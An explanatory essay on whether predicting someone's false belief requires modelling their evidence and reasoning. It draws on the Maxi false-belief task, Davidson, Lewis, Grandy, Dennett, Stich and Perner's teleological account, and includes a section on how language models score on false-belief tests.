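# Whether predicting someone's false belief requires modelling the evidence and reasoning behind it

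## What is being asked, and the false belief task

Mindreading, which psychologists also call theory of mind, is the ability to ascribe mental states to others and use them to predict or explain behaviour. We can foresee that a friend will mistakenly turn up on the wrong day, for example, and we can usually also say how she came to believe it was the right one. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how the prediction and the explanation are connected. On a reasons-based account, ascribing a belief means finding the person's reasons for holding it, so anyone who predicts the friend's mistake already has part of the explanation. On a tracking account, a predictor can reach the right answer from cues or regularities without representing the friend's reasons, and explaining her mistake is a further skill.

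### The Maxi task

Much of the evidence comes from false belief tasks, in which someone must say what a mistaken person thinks or will do. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first such task for children in 1983. *True Belief Belies False Belief* (Hedger and Fabricius, 2011) recounts its story. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a red cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back hungry. The correct answer is the red cupboard.

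Wimmer and Perner acted out two sketches of this kind for children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both sketches, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since children in the middle group had lost track of where the object started in only about a fifth of their errors. Later studies found that children pass at a younger age, and a 2001 meta-analysis of 178 studies, which Hedger and Fabricius summarise, found that half of children pass at three years and eight months.

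The belief has to be false for the test to work. If the chocolate had stayed put, a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Maxi. Hedger and Fabricius trace this reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued in 1978 that a chimpanzee's correct predictions of successful actions might rest on familiar associations. He suggested that a better test would ask the chimpanzee to predict a mistaken action.

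That rules out one shortcut but not others. One child may think that Maxi did not see the move, last saw the chocolate go into the red cupboard, and so has reason to think it is still there. Another may only have learned that people look for things where they left them. Both say "red", but only the first has represented anything that makes the belief reasonable from Maxi's point of view. Hedger and Fabricius describe another route, in which the child reasons that Maxi cannot see the chocolate, so he does not know where it is and will choose the wrong cupboard, which must be the red one because there are only two.

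A change to the story can make these routes give different predictions. If the mother calls out of the window that she has moved the chocolate to the green cupboard, Maxi has reason to think it is there, but a rule based only on where people left things still predicts the red cupboard. The rule can be patched by adding "unless someone has told them otherwise", but it is hard to say how much patching a rule can take before it amounts to a grasp of reasons.

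The philosopher Stephen Butterfill points out in his lecture notes *Knowledge of Mind* that adults nearly always give the expected answer and also think any other answer would be a mistake. This is odd, because a real boy might forget, or try the other cupboard on a whim. Their confidence makes more sense if they take the question to be about what Maxi *ought* to think, given what he saw. This only weakly supports the reasons-based account, though, because a strong regularity produces the same confidence. For example, people also think it a mistake to predict that a dropped cup will rise.

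### Access, evidence, reasoning and its quality

Someone predicting Maxi's mistake can represent more or less of how he came to make it. They can represent his access, meaning what he has seen, heard or been told. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, point out that one can treat access as a plain fact about what happened inside someone's field of vision, without thinking of a mental state. A predictor can also represent the evidence that Maxi's access gives him for or against a claim, the reasoning that takes him from this evidence to a belief, and whether that reasoning is sound or sloppy.

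For example, Nora is leaving the office one January evening when she sees that the hook where her colleague Sam hangs his coat is empty. She concludes that he has gone home. In fact, he is wearing his coat in the basement archive because it is cold there.

Suppose first that only Nora's access differs. She never looks at the hook, but she notices that Sam's bicycle is missing from the rack (he has lent it to someone). The missing bicycle supports "Sam has gone home" about as well as the empty hook did, and she reasons from it in the same way and just as soundly. Someone who only wants to know what she believes doesn't need to know whether she saw the empty hook or the missing bicycle.

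The evidence can change while her access stays the same. Nora looks at the same empty hook, but in a July heatwave, when she knows that Sam seldom brings a coat. The sight is identical and supports much less. If she believes things as firmly as the signs warrant, she will be confident in January and unsure in July, and a predictor who records only what she saw will miss the difference. (Her knowledge of Sam's summer habits rests on things she saw earlier, so "access" here has to mean access to the matter in hand.)

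In the January case, Nora's reasoning can vary while her evidence stays the same. Sam often goes home at this hour, but he also often goes out for a sandwich before working late, and the empty hook is consistent with both. Nora concludes that he has gone home. If she had thought of his late shifts, she might have concluded that he had gone for a sandwich, and either guess would have been reasonable. Predicting her belief therefore requires knowing her train of thought as well as what she saw and what it supports.

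The quality of Nora's reasoning is harder to isolate. With the same hook and the same season, the step from "no coat" to "gone home" is good enough if she wants to know whether to offer Sam a lift, but careless if she is about to lock the building for a long weekend. Some philosophers would object that the stakes affect whether she should *act* on the belief, not how good her reasoning is. On their view, access, evidence and reasoning together fix the quality, and only whether a predictor notices it can still vary. On either view, someone can follow Nora's step exactly without forming an opinion of it.

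On a tracking account, an interpreter predicting someone's false belief needs to track at most what that person has had access to, or some cue that goes along with it. On a reasons-based account, the interpreter must also model the person's evidence and reasoning. Defenders of the reasons-based account disagree about whether an interpreter should expect other people to reason well or only to reason as the interpreter would in their place.

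### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that predicting a false belief requires modelling the evidence and reasoning behind it can refer to a conceptual, psychological or practical requirement. Evidence for one of these requirements is often not evidence for another.

On a conceptual reading, the claim is that someone ascribes a belief only if she represents some grounds for it. This has to be assessed mainly through arguments and imagined cases, since experiments hardly bear on it. In *Awareness of Belief*, Butterfill (2001) imagines a person who follows maps successfully without knowing why following them gets her where she wants to be. Someone could be in the same position with beliefs. She would know how people acquire them and what people go on to do, but could not say why anyone *should* hold a belief or act on it. Butterfill calls her skill "mindreading", in a narrower sense than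 the usual one, and contrasts it with "interpreting", the use of beliefs to give reasons. He counts both as awareness of belief, and suggests that Dennett had been describing mindreading and Donald Davidson interpreting. If his case is coherent, the conceptual requirement fails for at least one kind of belief ascription. A defender of the requirement has to reply that the woman is only using the vocabulary of belief to predict behaviour, not ascribing beliefs.

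The usual definitions of mindreading do not settle whether predicting a false belief requires modelling the evidence and reasoning behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists what mindreading minimally requires on the standard interpretation: representing attitudes such as belief and desire, representing their contents, and appreciating how the attitudes interrelate. The list omits evidence, though someone who thinks modelling it is required could try to include it under how attitudes interrelate.

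People also understand reports of belief without hearing the grounds for them. In an experiment from *Epistemology for Beginners*, a puppet reached for one of two boxes, and the experimenter told young children that the puppet believed a coin was in that box and was mistaken. The children then had to say where the coin was, without being told why the puppet held this belief. In a standard false belief task, by contrast, the child has to work out the belief from what a character did or did not perceive. Understanding a reported belief without its grounds counts somewhat against the conceptual requirement, but not decisively, since a listener may assume that there is some reason for the belief.

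The psychological version of the claim is that people actually predict false beliefs by modelling the reasons behind them. Experiments can provide evidence about this by showing which errors people make, how fast they answer, which changes to a story disrupt their predictions, and how they explain their answers. A proof that a predictor could work without modelling reasons would not refute this version, because people might still predict by modelling them.

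On a practical reading, the claim is that a predictor that doesn't model the reasons for a belief will get the belief wrong in enough cases to matter. Testing this requires a success rate over a wide range of cases, and the range matters as much as the rate. Suppose that nine in ten of the false beliefs in a test set arise because an object moved while the person was away. A rule that handles only those cases scores 90%, but it may score far lower on people who have been lied to or have drawn a bad inference.

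In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) separate the question of whether a model gives the same answers as people from the question of whether it computes them in the same way. This distinction is close to the one between the practical and psychological readings. They note that a lookup table can return the right product of two numbers, but nobody would conclude from this that it had learned the multiplication procedure people use. They think that much of the disagreement about language models comes from confusing the two questions. Most of the favourable evidence concerns matching answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered stories that test whether the computation is like ours.

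One can therefore consistently hold that people reason their way to each other's beliefs and that a good set of rules would predict just as well. Someone who takes the conceptual requirement seriously can also accept that a tracker predicts perfectly and still deny that it ascribes beliefs.

### How a language model takes the test

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to assign a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. By picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating, it writes. A base model has had only this training. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in answering questions and following requests, and the familiar chatbots are of this kind. Researchers can put a false belief story to such a model as they would to a child, by asking a question and scoring the written answer. They can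 also break the story off before the crucial word and read out which word the model favours. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did this with 41 small and mid-sized models. In a typical passage John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket, either while John is there or while he is away. The text stops at "John thinks the book is in the". The measure is the log odds of the two places:

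$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{box})}{p(\text{basket})}$$

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses this base-2 form, in which a value of 2 means that the model gives the box four times the probability of the basket. A positive value counts as correct if John was away and as an error if he watched the move. Accuracy ignores the size of the preference, so a model that slightly favours "box" scores the same as one that is nearly certain. The model also does not have to give John's reasons. The method provides direct evidence about the practical reading of "requires" but only indirect evidence about how the model arrived at its preference.

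### Predicting a belief and predicting an action

The question "Where will Maxi look?" is about an action, while "Where does Maxi think the chocolate is?" is about a belief. Children's results on the two largely agree, but the answer to the first also depends on what Maxi wants. In a later part of Wimmer and Perner's sketches, the protagonist wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to inform a friend truthfully. He has the same belief in both versions, but he will send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, where the object actually is. Children who had answered the search question correctly were also right about where he would send the other person 85% of the time.

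Reasons can therefore enter at two points, between evidence and belief and between belief and action. Perner and colleagues describe two ways of understanding the step from belief to action. A predictor may treat it as a lawlike regularity, in which people who want something and believe that a certain act will bring it about perform that act. Or the predictor may see the act as something the agent has, or thinks he has, good reason to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, those who regard everyday psychology as a theory usually assume that predicting an action and explaining it both require representing the agent's state of mind. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether the predictor must also represent what the belief rests on. Someone could hold a reasons-based view of the step to action and a tracking view of the step to belief.

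Trott and colleagues found that both people and language models were more likely to give the false-belief answer after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the".

Language models can also be far better at answering questions about what a character knows than about what she will do. *SimpleToM* (2024), a test built for them, has separate questions about whether a character is aware of some fact, what she will do next, and how to judge what she does. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran it on three fairly small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. With two possible answers, guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model must have been biased towards the wrong action. Adding a reminder about the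 character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. *SimpleToM* reports a drop of at least 30% from awareness to behaviour in larger models as well, including GPT-5.

This result does not establish a clean split between predicting beliefs and predicting actions. The awareness question is close to asking what information the character had access to, and a model could answer it without working out what the character believes instead. The behaviour question depends on everyday knowledge of what people do in shops and kitchens as well as on the character's state of mind. The size of the gap also varies. On OpenToM, another test that Saxena and colleagues used, the gap between attitude questions and questions about beliefs over several steps ranged from 8.5 percentage points to slightly below zero.

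## Ascribing beliefs by finding reasons: charity, humanity and the intentional stance

The best-known philosophical argument for a reasons-based account is that behaviour alone is compatible with many different sets of beliefs and desires, and only the assumption that the person is rational narrows these down. An interpreter can therefore ascribe an error only if she can make sense of it, because an error that made no sense would undermine the assumption she relies on to ascribe any belief or desire.

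### Why behaviour is not enough

Suppose that Ana takes an umbrella to work. Carrying it is a nuisance, with a cost of $c$, and if it rains the umbrella saves her from a soaking, which is worth $b$ to her. If she chooses sensibly, she takes it whenever her probability of rain, $p$, is high enough:

$$p\,b > c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{b}$$

If she minds a soaking twice as much as carrying the umbrella, taking it shows that she thinks rain is more likely than not. If she minds a soaking twenty times as much, it shows only that she puts the chance of rain above 5%. Someone who sees her leave the house can't tell whether she thinks rain is likely or just hates getting wet.

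More observations help. If Ana would rather bet £10 on rain than on a dry day, she probably thinks rain is more likely. But this inference already credits her with some beliefs and some rationality, because it assumes that she understands the bet, wants the money equally in either weather, and picks the option she thinks better.

It also isn't enough to assume that people's actions fit their beliefs and desires. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discusses the rule that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. He considers the rule true by definition, but points out that it constrains only how the ascribed beliefs and desires relate to each other. For example, one could claim that Maxi goes to the red cupboard because he wants to avoid the chocolate and thinks it is in the green one. This explanation is coherent and fits what he does, but Maxi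 is hungry and saw the chocolate go into the red cupboard. To rule out the explanation, an interpreter needs some further assumption about what people want and how their beliefs depend on their evidence.

A defender of a tracking account can accept all this and say that the further assumption is only the regularity that people tend to believe what they have seen. The usual reply is that nobody could have discovered this regularity without already being able to tell what people believe. Davidson's work on interpretation starts from the position of someone who cannot yet do this.

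### Davidson and Lewis on interpreting a stranger

Davidson first wrote about reasons for action. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he argued that we explain an action by citing something the agent wanted and a belief that acting in this way would serve it. Together these show what made the action reasonable from the agent's point of view, so Davidson called such explanations rationalizations, without implying that the agent is making excuses. He added that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason, so a reason explains an action only if it also caused it.

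The same gap can exist between evidence and belief. Suppose that Nora, leaving the office, sees that the coat hook and the place in the bicycle rack are both empty, but only the missing bicycle makes her think that Sam has gone home. An interpreter who notices the hook has found a good reason for Nora's belief and will predict it correctly, but he will be wrong about why she holds it. An interpreter can therefore predict a belief by finding *a* reason for it, but to explain it, he must find the reason that actually led the person to hold it.

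In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unfamiliar language. Suppose a speaker, Kurt, says "Es regnet". The interpreter can't start from what Kurt believes or what his words mean, because she is trying to find out both. She may be able to tell that he holds the sentence true, but this depends on both his beliefs and the sentence's meaning, so it doesn't determine either. Davidson's solution was to hold belief constant by assuming that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings. If Kurt regularly holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him, the interpreter can take the sentence to mean that it is raining.

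Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, draws from Davidson the lesson that the principle of charity is not optional. On Davidson's view, an interpreter who found a speaker wrong about nearly everything would have no grounds for thinking that she had understood him. In a later passage, which luisoswald quotes on Substack, Davidson counts accepting views that are "sensible in the light of evidence" among the norms of rationality.

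Charity allows an interpreter to ascribe mistakes. If Kurt says "Es regnet" while a garden sprinkler is hitting the window, the interpreter could take the sentence to mean "water is hitting the window". But if he has otherwise said it only when it was raining, it is much simpler to suppose that he has mistaken the sprinkler for rain. She can ascribe this error because she can see how he made it and already understands most of what he says.

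McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that ascribing beliefs requires charity. He argues that if interpretation were charitable by its nature, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world would not arise. Since they plainly do, he concludes that Davidson is wrong. This would not have troubled Davidson much, because he came to think that the nature of belief answers the sceptic. But McGinn's objection shows that Davidson's argument has to establish that a massively mistaken mind is impossible, not just hard to interpret.

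Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, states the problem more generally. He supposes that we know every physical fact about someone called Karl, including his whole physical history, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. His rationalization principle requires us to ascribe beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational, meaning that it best serves his desires given his beliefs. His version of the principle of charity requires us to represent Karl as believing and desiring what we would in his place. For beliefs, this means assuming that Karl draws conclusions from experience in the same basic way we do, and working out what he would conclude from his life history of evidence and training rather than ours.

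Lewis's version therefore allows for error from the start. If Karl grew up among people who told him that whales are fish, we should ascribe that belief to him, since we would have believed it too. Of the two principles, only charity excludes the story in which Maxi is avoiding the chocolate, because it requires us to consider what someone with Maxi's evidence would believe.

Even with such constraints, more than one interpretation may remain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, interpretation is indeterminate, so there can never be a uniquely correct way of determining what someone means and believes. This weakens the claim that rationality narrows the candidates to one, but the argument requires only that rationality exclude most of them.

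Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also calls his first statement of the problem unduly individualistic, because Karl is one of many creatures of his kind. If the principles apply primarily to the kind, an individual like Karl can break them badly and still have beliefs. This would weaken the third step of the argument, because one person's belief could be unintelligible as long as people's beliefs are generally intelligible.

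### Grandy's party

The principle of charity works badly if an interpreter applies it to single beliefs by assuming that each one is true. That interpreter would conclude that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the green cupboard, because that is where it is, and would fail the false belief task.

Richard Grandy made this criticism with a different example in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). Paul has just arrived at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who really has a martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and he happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who wants Paul's remark to be true will take him to be talking about the man in the garden, but then can't explain how Paul came to know anything about this man. If Paul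 is talking about the man in front of him, he has made two mistakes, and the one about the drink is easy to explain, because people usually drink martinis from martini glasses. Grandy concluded that it is better to ascribe a false belief we can explain than a true one that Paul would have no apparent way of acquiring.

He proposed the principle of humanity instead. An interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that relate to one another and to the world much as her own do. In practice, she asks what she would believe in the other person's circumstances, and accepts the answer even when it is false. This gives the right answer for Maxi. It also explains why his access matters, because his circumstances include what he has seen but not his mother's trip to the green cupboard.

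The party example probably does not refute Davidson. Grandy was criticising the version of charity he found in W. V. Quine's work on translation, and on Davidson's developed version an interpreter should also attribute explicable errors rather than inexplicable truths. The more lasting difference is that an interpreter who assumes people are rational expects them to draw the conclusions their evidence supports, while one who follows the principle of humanity expects them to draw the conclusions she would draw herself, even if some of them are bad.

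### Dennett's procedure and the special genealogy

Dennett turned the same idea into a procedure for predicting behaviour, which he calls the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) contrasts it with two other strategies. We take the physical stance when we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we ignore those details and assume that the thing will work as designed, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have on the same basis. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

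For false beliefs, the difficult part is working out what the agent ought to believe. Dennett starts with a rule for true beliefs, which is to ascribe all the truths relevant to the agent's interests that its experience so far has made available. People normally know what they have been exposed to. If a man was present, sighted and awake while someone loaded a gun, we need an extraordinary story before we accept that he didn't know it was loaded. The rule is restricted to relevant truths because people in a room don't normally come to know, for example, the ratio of those wearing spectacles to those wearing trousers, though any of them could work it out. Dennett admits that the rule ascribes slightly too much, because people forget things, and that it leaves out false beliefs altogether.

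Dennett writes that ascribing a false belief "requires a special genealogy", a history of how the person came to believe it, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. In one of his examples, a person falsely believes something because he truly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is pretty clever, and that Jones did not intend to deceive him. In another, a person falsely believes that there is a snake on a barstool because he truly believes that he *seems* to see one, that he is sitting in a bar less than a yard from the barstool, and so on. The falsehood has to enter somewhere, and Dennett mentions hallucination, illusion, ordinary misperception, failing memory and fraud as possible sources.

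Maxi's belief has such a genealogy, although none of these sources produced it. He saw the chocolate correctly, he remembers correctly where he put it, and nobody has lied to him. He also knows that chocolate doesn't move by itself. His belief is false only because someone moved the chocolate while he was out. Anyone who can list these true beliefs can see why he holds the false one and what would change his mind.

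Dennett could mean that a false belief must have a history made up mainly of true ones, or that the person ascribing it must know that history. He tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they are not. Dennett thinks we would need a bit of a story before we accepted that the man really believed that rabbits are birds. We don't usually ask for a story when someone is mistaken about which day the bins go out, and the children who learned that a puppet wrongly believed a coin was in a certain box didn't get one either. An interpreter who assumes that an ordinary mistake has some sensible history is still making an assumption about reasons, but she hasn't modelled any particular reasons.

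The snake example also seems to require too much of the believer. A toddler who takes a coiled rope for a snake may have no beliefs at all about how things seem to him. Bennett describes a way of ascribing errors to animals that avoids this difficulty. Suppose an animal gets food in many different ways, with no single stimulus triggering them all. One then collects the situations in which it acts as though it could get food. In most of these, it really can. The rest are significantly similar to those, given its senses. If the wind blows a fly-sized, fly-shaped piece of bark past the animal and it swallows it, one can say the animal wrongly thought it was getting food.

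Bennett's method explains an animal's error by the situation's likeness to others, without requiring the animal to have grounds for its belief. The method can be extended to Maxi, because looking where one left something succeeds in many similar situations. It is harder to extend to the man who believed Jones, because this occasion would have to resemble others on which he takes a speaker to be clever and sincere. An interpreter who describes that resemblance is already describing how things look to the man, including his reasons for trusting Jones.

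### Predictive success and what someone ought to believe

Dennett's account contains a tension. The intentional stance ascribes the beliefs an agent *ought* to have, but its use is justified by how well it predicts. Dennett even holds that really believing something is nothing more than being a system whose most predictive interpretation, from the intentional stance, includes that belief. If prediction is the test, it is not obvious why the stance should rely on what an agent ought to believe. A table of what people with various experiences usually go on to believe might predict better.

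Dennett answers by pointing to how much the stance can predict from little information. He imagines a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth, and has it compete with a human at prediction. A telephone rings and Mrs. Gardner answers. From her side of the conversation, the human gathers that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up a bottle of wine, and so predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but it has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way, and it can't understand how the human knew. Dennett concludes that a Martian who didn't see us as intentional systems would miss a real pattern. If one bottle shop were shut, the husband would go to another, and only someone who knows what he is trying to do can see that the closure would make little difference.

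The example shows that beliefs and desires reveal patterns that physics, for practical purposes, doesn't, but not that finding these patterns requires asking what people ought to believe. A neighbour who has noticed that the Gardners' car always turns up after such calls could win the same contest. She might not do as well if the boss cancelled, and the best practical argument for working from reasons is that its predictions hold up when circumstances change in unfamiliar ways.

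Dennett also holds that people can use the intentional stance successfully without any theory of why others are mostly rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, finds one explanation in Dennett's writings, which is that natural selection favours true beliefs and sound ways of forming them. Stich replies that it favours *useful* beliefs. For example, an animal that falls ill after one meal may do best to avoid everything that looks similar, even if most of those foods are harmless. He adds that a way of reasoning can usually give the right answer and still be invalid.

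Stich also doubts that "ought to believe" is clear enough to guide predictions. He asks whether President Nixon ought to have believed that he would not be impeached. It is hard to say what would settle the question. Yet someone who knew Nixon, his advisers and the mood in Congress might have had a good idea of what he actually believed.

### The lemonade stand

Stich's main objection concerns irrational beliefs. In this essay, which first appeared in 1981, he describes buying a drink at a neighbourhood boy's lemonade stand and getting too little change. A strict user of the intentional stance would look for beliefs or desires that make the boy's behaviour rational, such as a belief that a quarter is worth only 23 cents or a desire to cheat his customer of two cents. Stich says he would assume neither, and his first thought would be that the boy isn't yet very good at doing sums in his head.

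We explain adults' mistakes in the same way. Stich imagines an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made an error in a calculation he had to do by hand, or forgotten to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Neither explanation is paradoxical, but an ideally rational agent could not make either mistake, because it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Stich argues that if Dennett were right about what belief is, we could no longer describe such lapses, and psychologists who study bad reasoning would be studying something incoherent.

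Stich thinks Dennett wavers between two replies. The "hard line" is that talk of beliefs breaks down when people are irrational, so we have to fall back on the design or physical stance. Stich quotes Dennett conceding that chess players do predict lapses, as in "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". Dennett regards such predictions as loose generalisations about human frailty, which would become predictions from the design or physical stance if anyone supported them rigorously. The "soft line" allows us to ascribe beliefs to imperfectly rational agents, whose particular defects we discover by observation. Dennett has resisted writing a fixed amount of error into the theory of belief, comparing this to a rule of chess that would permit a certain number of illegal moves. But elsewhere he accepts that people learn many generalisations about each other's beliefs, and insists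 only that these rest on a normative framework.

Stich proposes instead that we measure other people against ourselves. On his account, when we say that someone believes something, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it sincerely. Familiar kinds of irrationality then cause no difficulty, because we are prone to them as well, but unfamiliar kinds do. Stich's example is Otto, a factory worker whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We don't accept this, and suspect that he was asleep, hadn't learned his instructions or had some sinister motive.

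Another of Stich's characters, a safety engineer called Oscar, shows that the two standards can lead to different predictions. Oscar has data that logically entail an equation, and any competent engineer knows that this equation indicates danger. He does nothing, and there is an explosion. But the theorem needed to derive the equation from the data was proved only six months later. A perfect reasoner with Oscar's evidence would have seen the danger, but a predictor who asks what she would have concluded in his place will correctly expect him to miss it.

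Dennett's reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), returns to the lemonade stand. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed, and to hand over the missing two cents. We expect this because we assume that he believes he gave the right change, wants to be honest, and can do the sum once he thinks about it. Most of what we predict about the boy therefore still depends on treating him as rational. But Dennett thinks we can't say exactly which false belief the boy had when he made the mistake. He may have got the subtraction wrong or misjudged the coins in his hand, and there may be no fact about what he believed that decides between these.

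Dennett also argues that Stich's proposal to measure people against ourselves still relies on an idealised standard. When we ask what we would think in someone's place, he says, we work out what it would make sense to think, rather than recalling our past mistakes. Our best judgment about this is also our best judgment about what anyone ought to think.

The first part of this reply is convincing about how we treat the boy after the slip, but less so about the slip itself. Some children learning subtraction always take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so get 25 for 32 − 17. A teacher who has noticed a pupil doing this can predict exactly which false answer he will believe, and can explain it. The ideal standard only helps her see that the answer is wrong. The second part fails for Oscar and for the pupil for a similar reason. A predictor can know the right conclusion and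 still expect someone to miss it, often because she remembers making similar mistakes herself. How well people predict one another's irrational judgments is a question for experiments.

These cases support a tracking account less than they may appear to. The teacher follows her pupil's reasoning column by column, even though she doesn't assume that he reasons well. The customer who thinks that the boy is bad at sums has also thought, if only vaguely, about how the boy arrived at the change. Stich's examples refute the idea that ascribing a belief means finding good reasons for it, but it may still mean working out how the person arrived at it, whether they reasoned well or badly.

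### Which requirement the argument supports

The argument from interpretation supports only a weak form of the conceptual reading of "requires". If Davidson and Lewis are right, someone whose supposed beliefs bore no sensible relation to his evidence or his actions would not have beliefs at all. This constrains his beliefs taken together, but it doesn't follow that anyone who ascribes a particular false belief to him must find the reasons behind it. In an example of Dennett's, Jacques shoots a Frenchman called Pierre in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests him on the spot, Tom reads about it in *The Times*, and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, although they came to believe it in very different ways. We can ascribe the belief to Boris without knowing that he read it in *Pravda*.

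The argument's starting point also limits what it can establish. A radical interpreter knows nothing yet about what anyone believes, and may well need to assume rationality to begin. But people who predict where Maxi will look have spent years hearing others say what they think, and could have picked up regularities from this. The assumption of rationality might therefore be needed for the first ascriptions but play no part in most later ones.

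On the psychological reading, the argument provides little evidence. Nobody has ever known every physical fact about a person, as Lewis's interpreter does about Karl, so Lewis's principles can hardly describe how a four-year-old thinks. Dennett claims that people use the intentional strategy all the time, but he supports this with familiar examples, not experiments. Psychologists who hold a teleological account claim that children explain actions by objective reasons for them, and they can test this claim.

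Dennett comes closest to defending the practical reading. He holds that the strategy works with people almost all the time and is often the only practical one. But he limits this claim to the methods now available, and allows that there may someday be other strategies for ascribing beliefs and predicting behaviour.

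## Children's grasp of reasons: the teleological account

The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler have developed a reasons-based account of how children actually predict people, so experiments can test it. They call it teleological, from the Greek word for a goal. In *Pro-social cognition*, Roessler and Perner (2015) give the example of Max, who takes an umbrella. An adult might say that he wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will help. A young child can explain the same action by two facts, that getting wet is unpleasant and that umbrellas prevent it. The child needs to know only what is good for Max and how he can get it, whereas an interpreter applying philosophical charity has to make Max's beliefs and desires fit together.

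Perner and colleagues call this "pure teleology". It works well when people know the relevant facts, but it fails for Maxi. His chocolate is in the green cupboard, so he has reason to look there, and most three-year-olds say he will. On the teleological account, these children have correctly worked out where it would be good for him to look.

### From facts to perspectives

On this account, children from about the age of four apply the same reasoning within another person's perspective. A child keeps a record of the events that Maxi could see or was told about, which leaves out his mother moving the chocolate to the green cupboard. The child then supposes that things are as the record describes them, with the chocolate still where Maxi put it, and asks what there would be reason to think and do in that case. There would be reason to think the chocolate is still there and to look there, so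 she ascribes this belief and this action to Maxi. Perner and Roessler call this "teleology in perspective".

Most of the child's reasoning is about the chocolate. She doesn't have to imagine being Maxi, contrary to what simulation theorists propose, and she doesn't need a rule about people, such as "someone who hasn't seen a thing move will think it is still where it was".

If a child works out where Maxi thinks the chocolate is by supposing that it stayed put, she reasons as she does when asked, "If nobody had moved the chocolate, where would it be?" The teleological account therefore predicts that she will give the same answer to both questions, even when it is wrong. The rival theories give no reason to expect this. A child who applies a rule about what people believe doesn't need to consider what would have happened otherwise. Nor does a child who imagines being Maxi, because Maxi doesn't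 know that anything has moved.

The account also implies that children should find conflicting goals as hard to understand as false beliefs, since a child using pure teleology considers only what is good from everyone's point of view. Perner and colleagues describe a game in which three children raced to fill a stack with beads, which they could take from a common supply or from each other. Taking another player's beads makes sense only to a child who sees that what is desirable for one player is not desirable for the other. Children who passed a false belief test took others' beads about two and a half times as often as those who failed. This gives the account some support, though a child might also avoid taking beads because it seems unkind.

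### Belief questions and counterfactual questions

Since 1998, several studies have found that three- and four-year-olds who do well on false belief questions also do well on counterfactual questions (about what would have happened if something had been different). But in most of these studies, the questions had only two plausible answers, the real location and the correct one. A child who cannot stop thinking about where the chocolate really is will get both kinds of question wrong, and she will get both right once she learns to set that location aside. Better self-control could therefore produce the correlation.

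To get round this, Rafetseder and Perner, in *Belief and Counterfactuality* (2018), used stories that allow another kind of mistake. A boy, Ben, leaves blue footprints on a floor. In one version he wipes them off before going out, and in the other he does not. While he is away, Sarah walks in and leaves red footprints. Children were asked what Ben thinks the floor looks like, and what it would look like if Sarah had not walked on it with dirty shoes. They answered each question by pointing to one of four pictures, which showed no footprints, red ones, blue ones or both.

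The right answer to both questions is "no footprints" if Ben wiped the floor and "blue footprints" if he didn't. In the second case, some children still pointed to the clean floor, apparently reasoning that without Sarah's dirty shoes there would be no dirt, and forgetting about Ben's. Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner (2014), in *Basic Conditional Reasoning*, describe this as a simpler strategy that imitates counterfactual reasoning. The child keeps the permanent features of the story, such as that dirty shoes leave marks, but ignores the facts particular to this occasion.

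The analysis covered 65 children aged three to seven. When Ben had wiped the floor, they averaged 1.63 out of 2 on the counterfactual questions and 1.33 on the belief questions. When he had left his footprints, the averages fell to 1.10 and 1.04. After allowing for age, scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.32 in the wiped-floor stories and 0.51 in the footprint stories. In the footprint stories, belief answers were more closely related to counterfactual answers than to success on a standard false belief task, with which they correlated at only 0.13.

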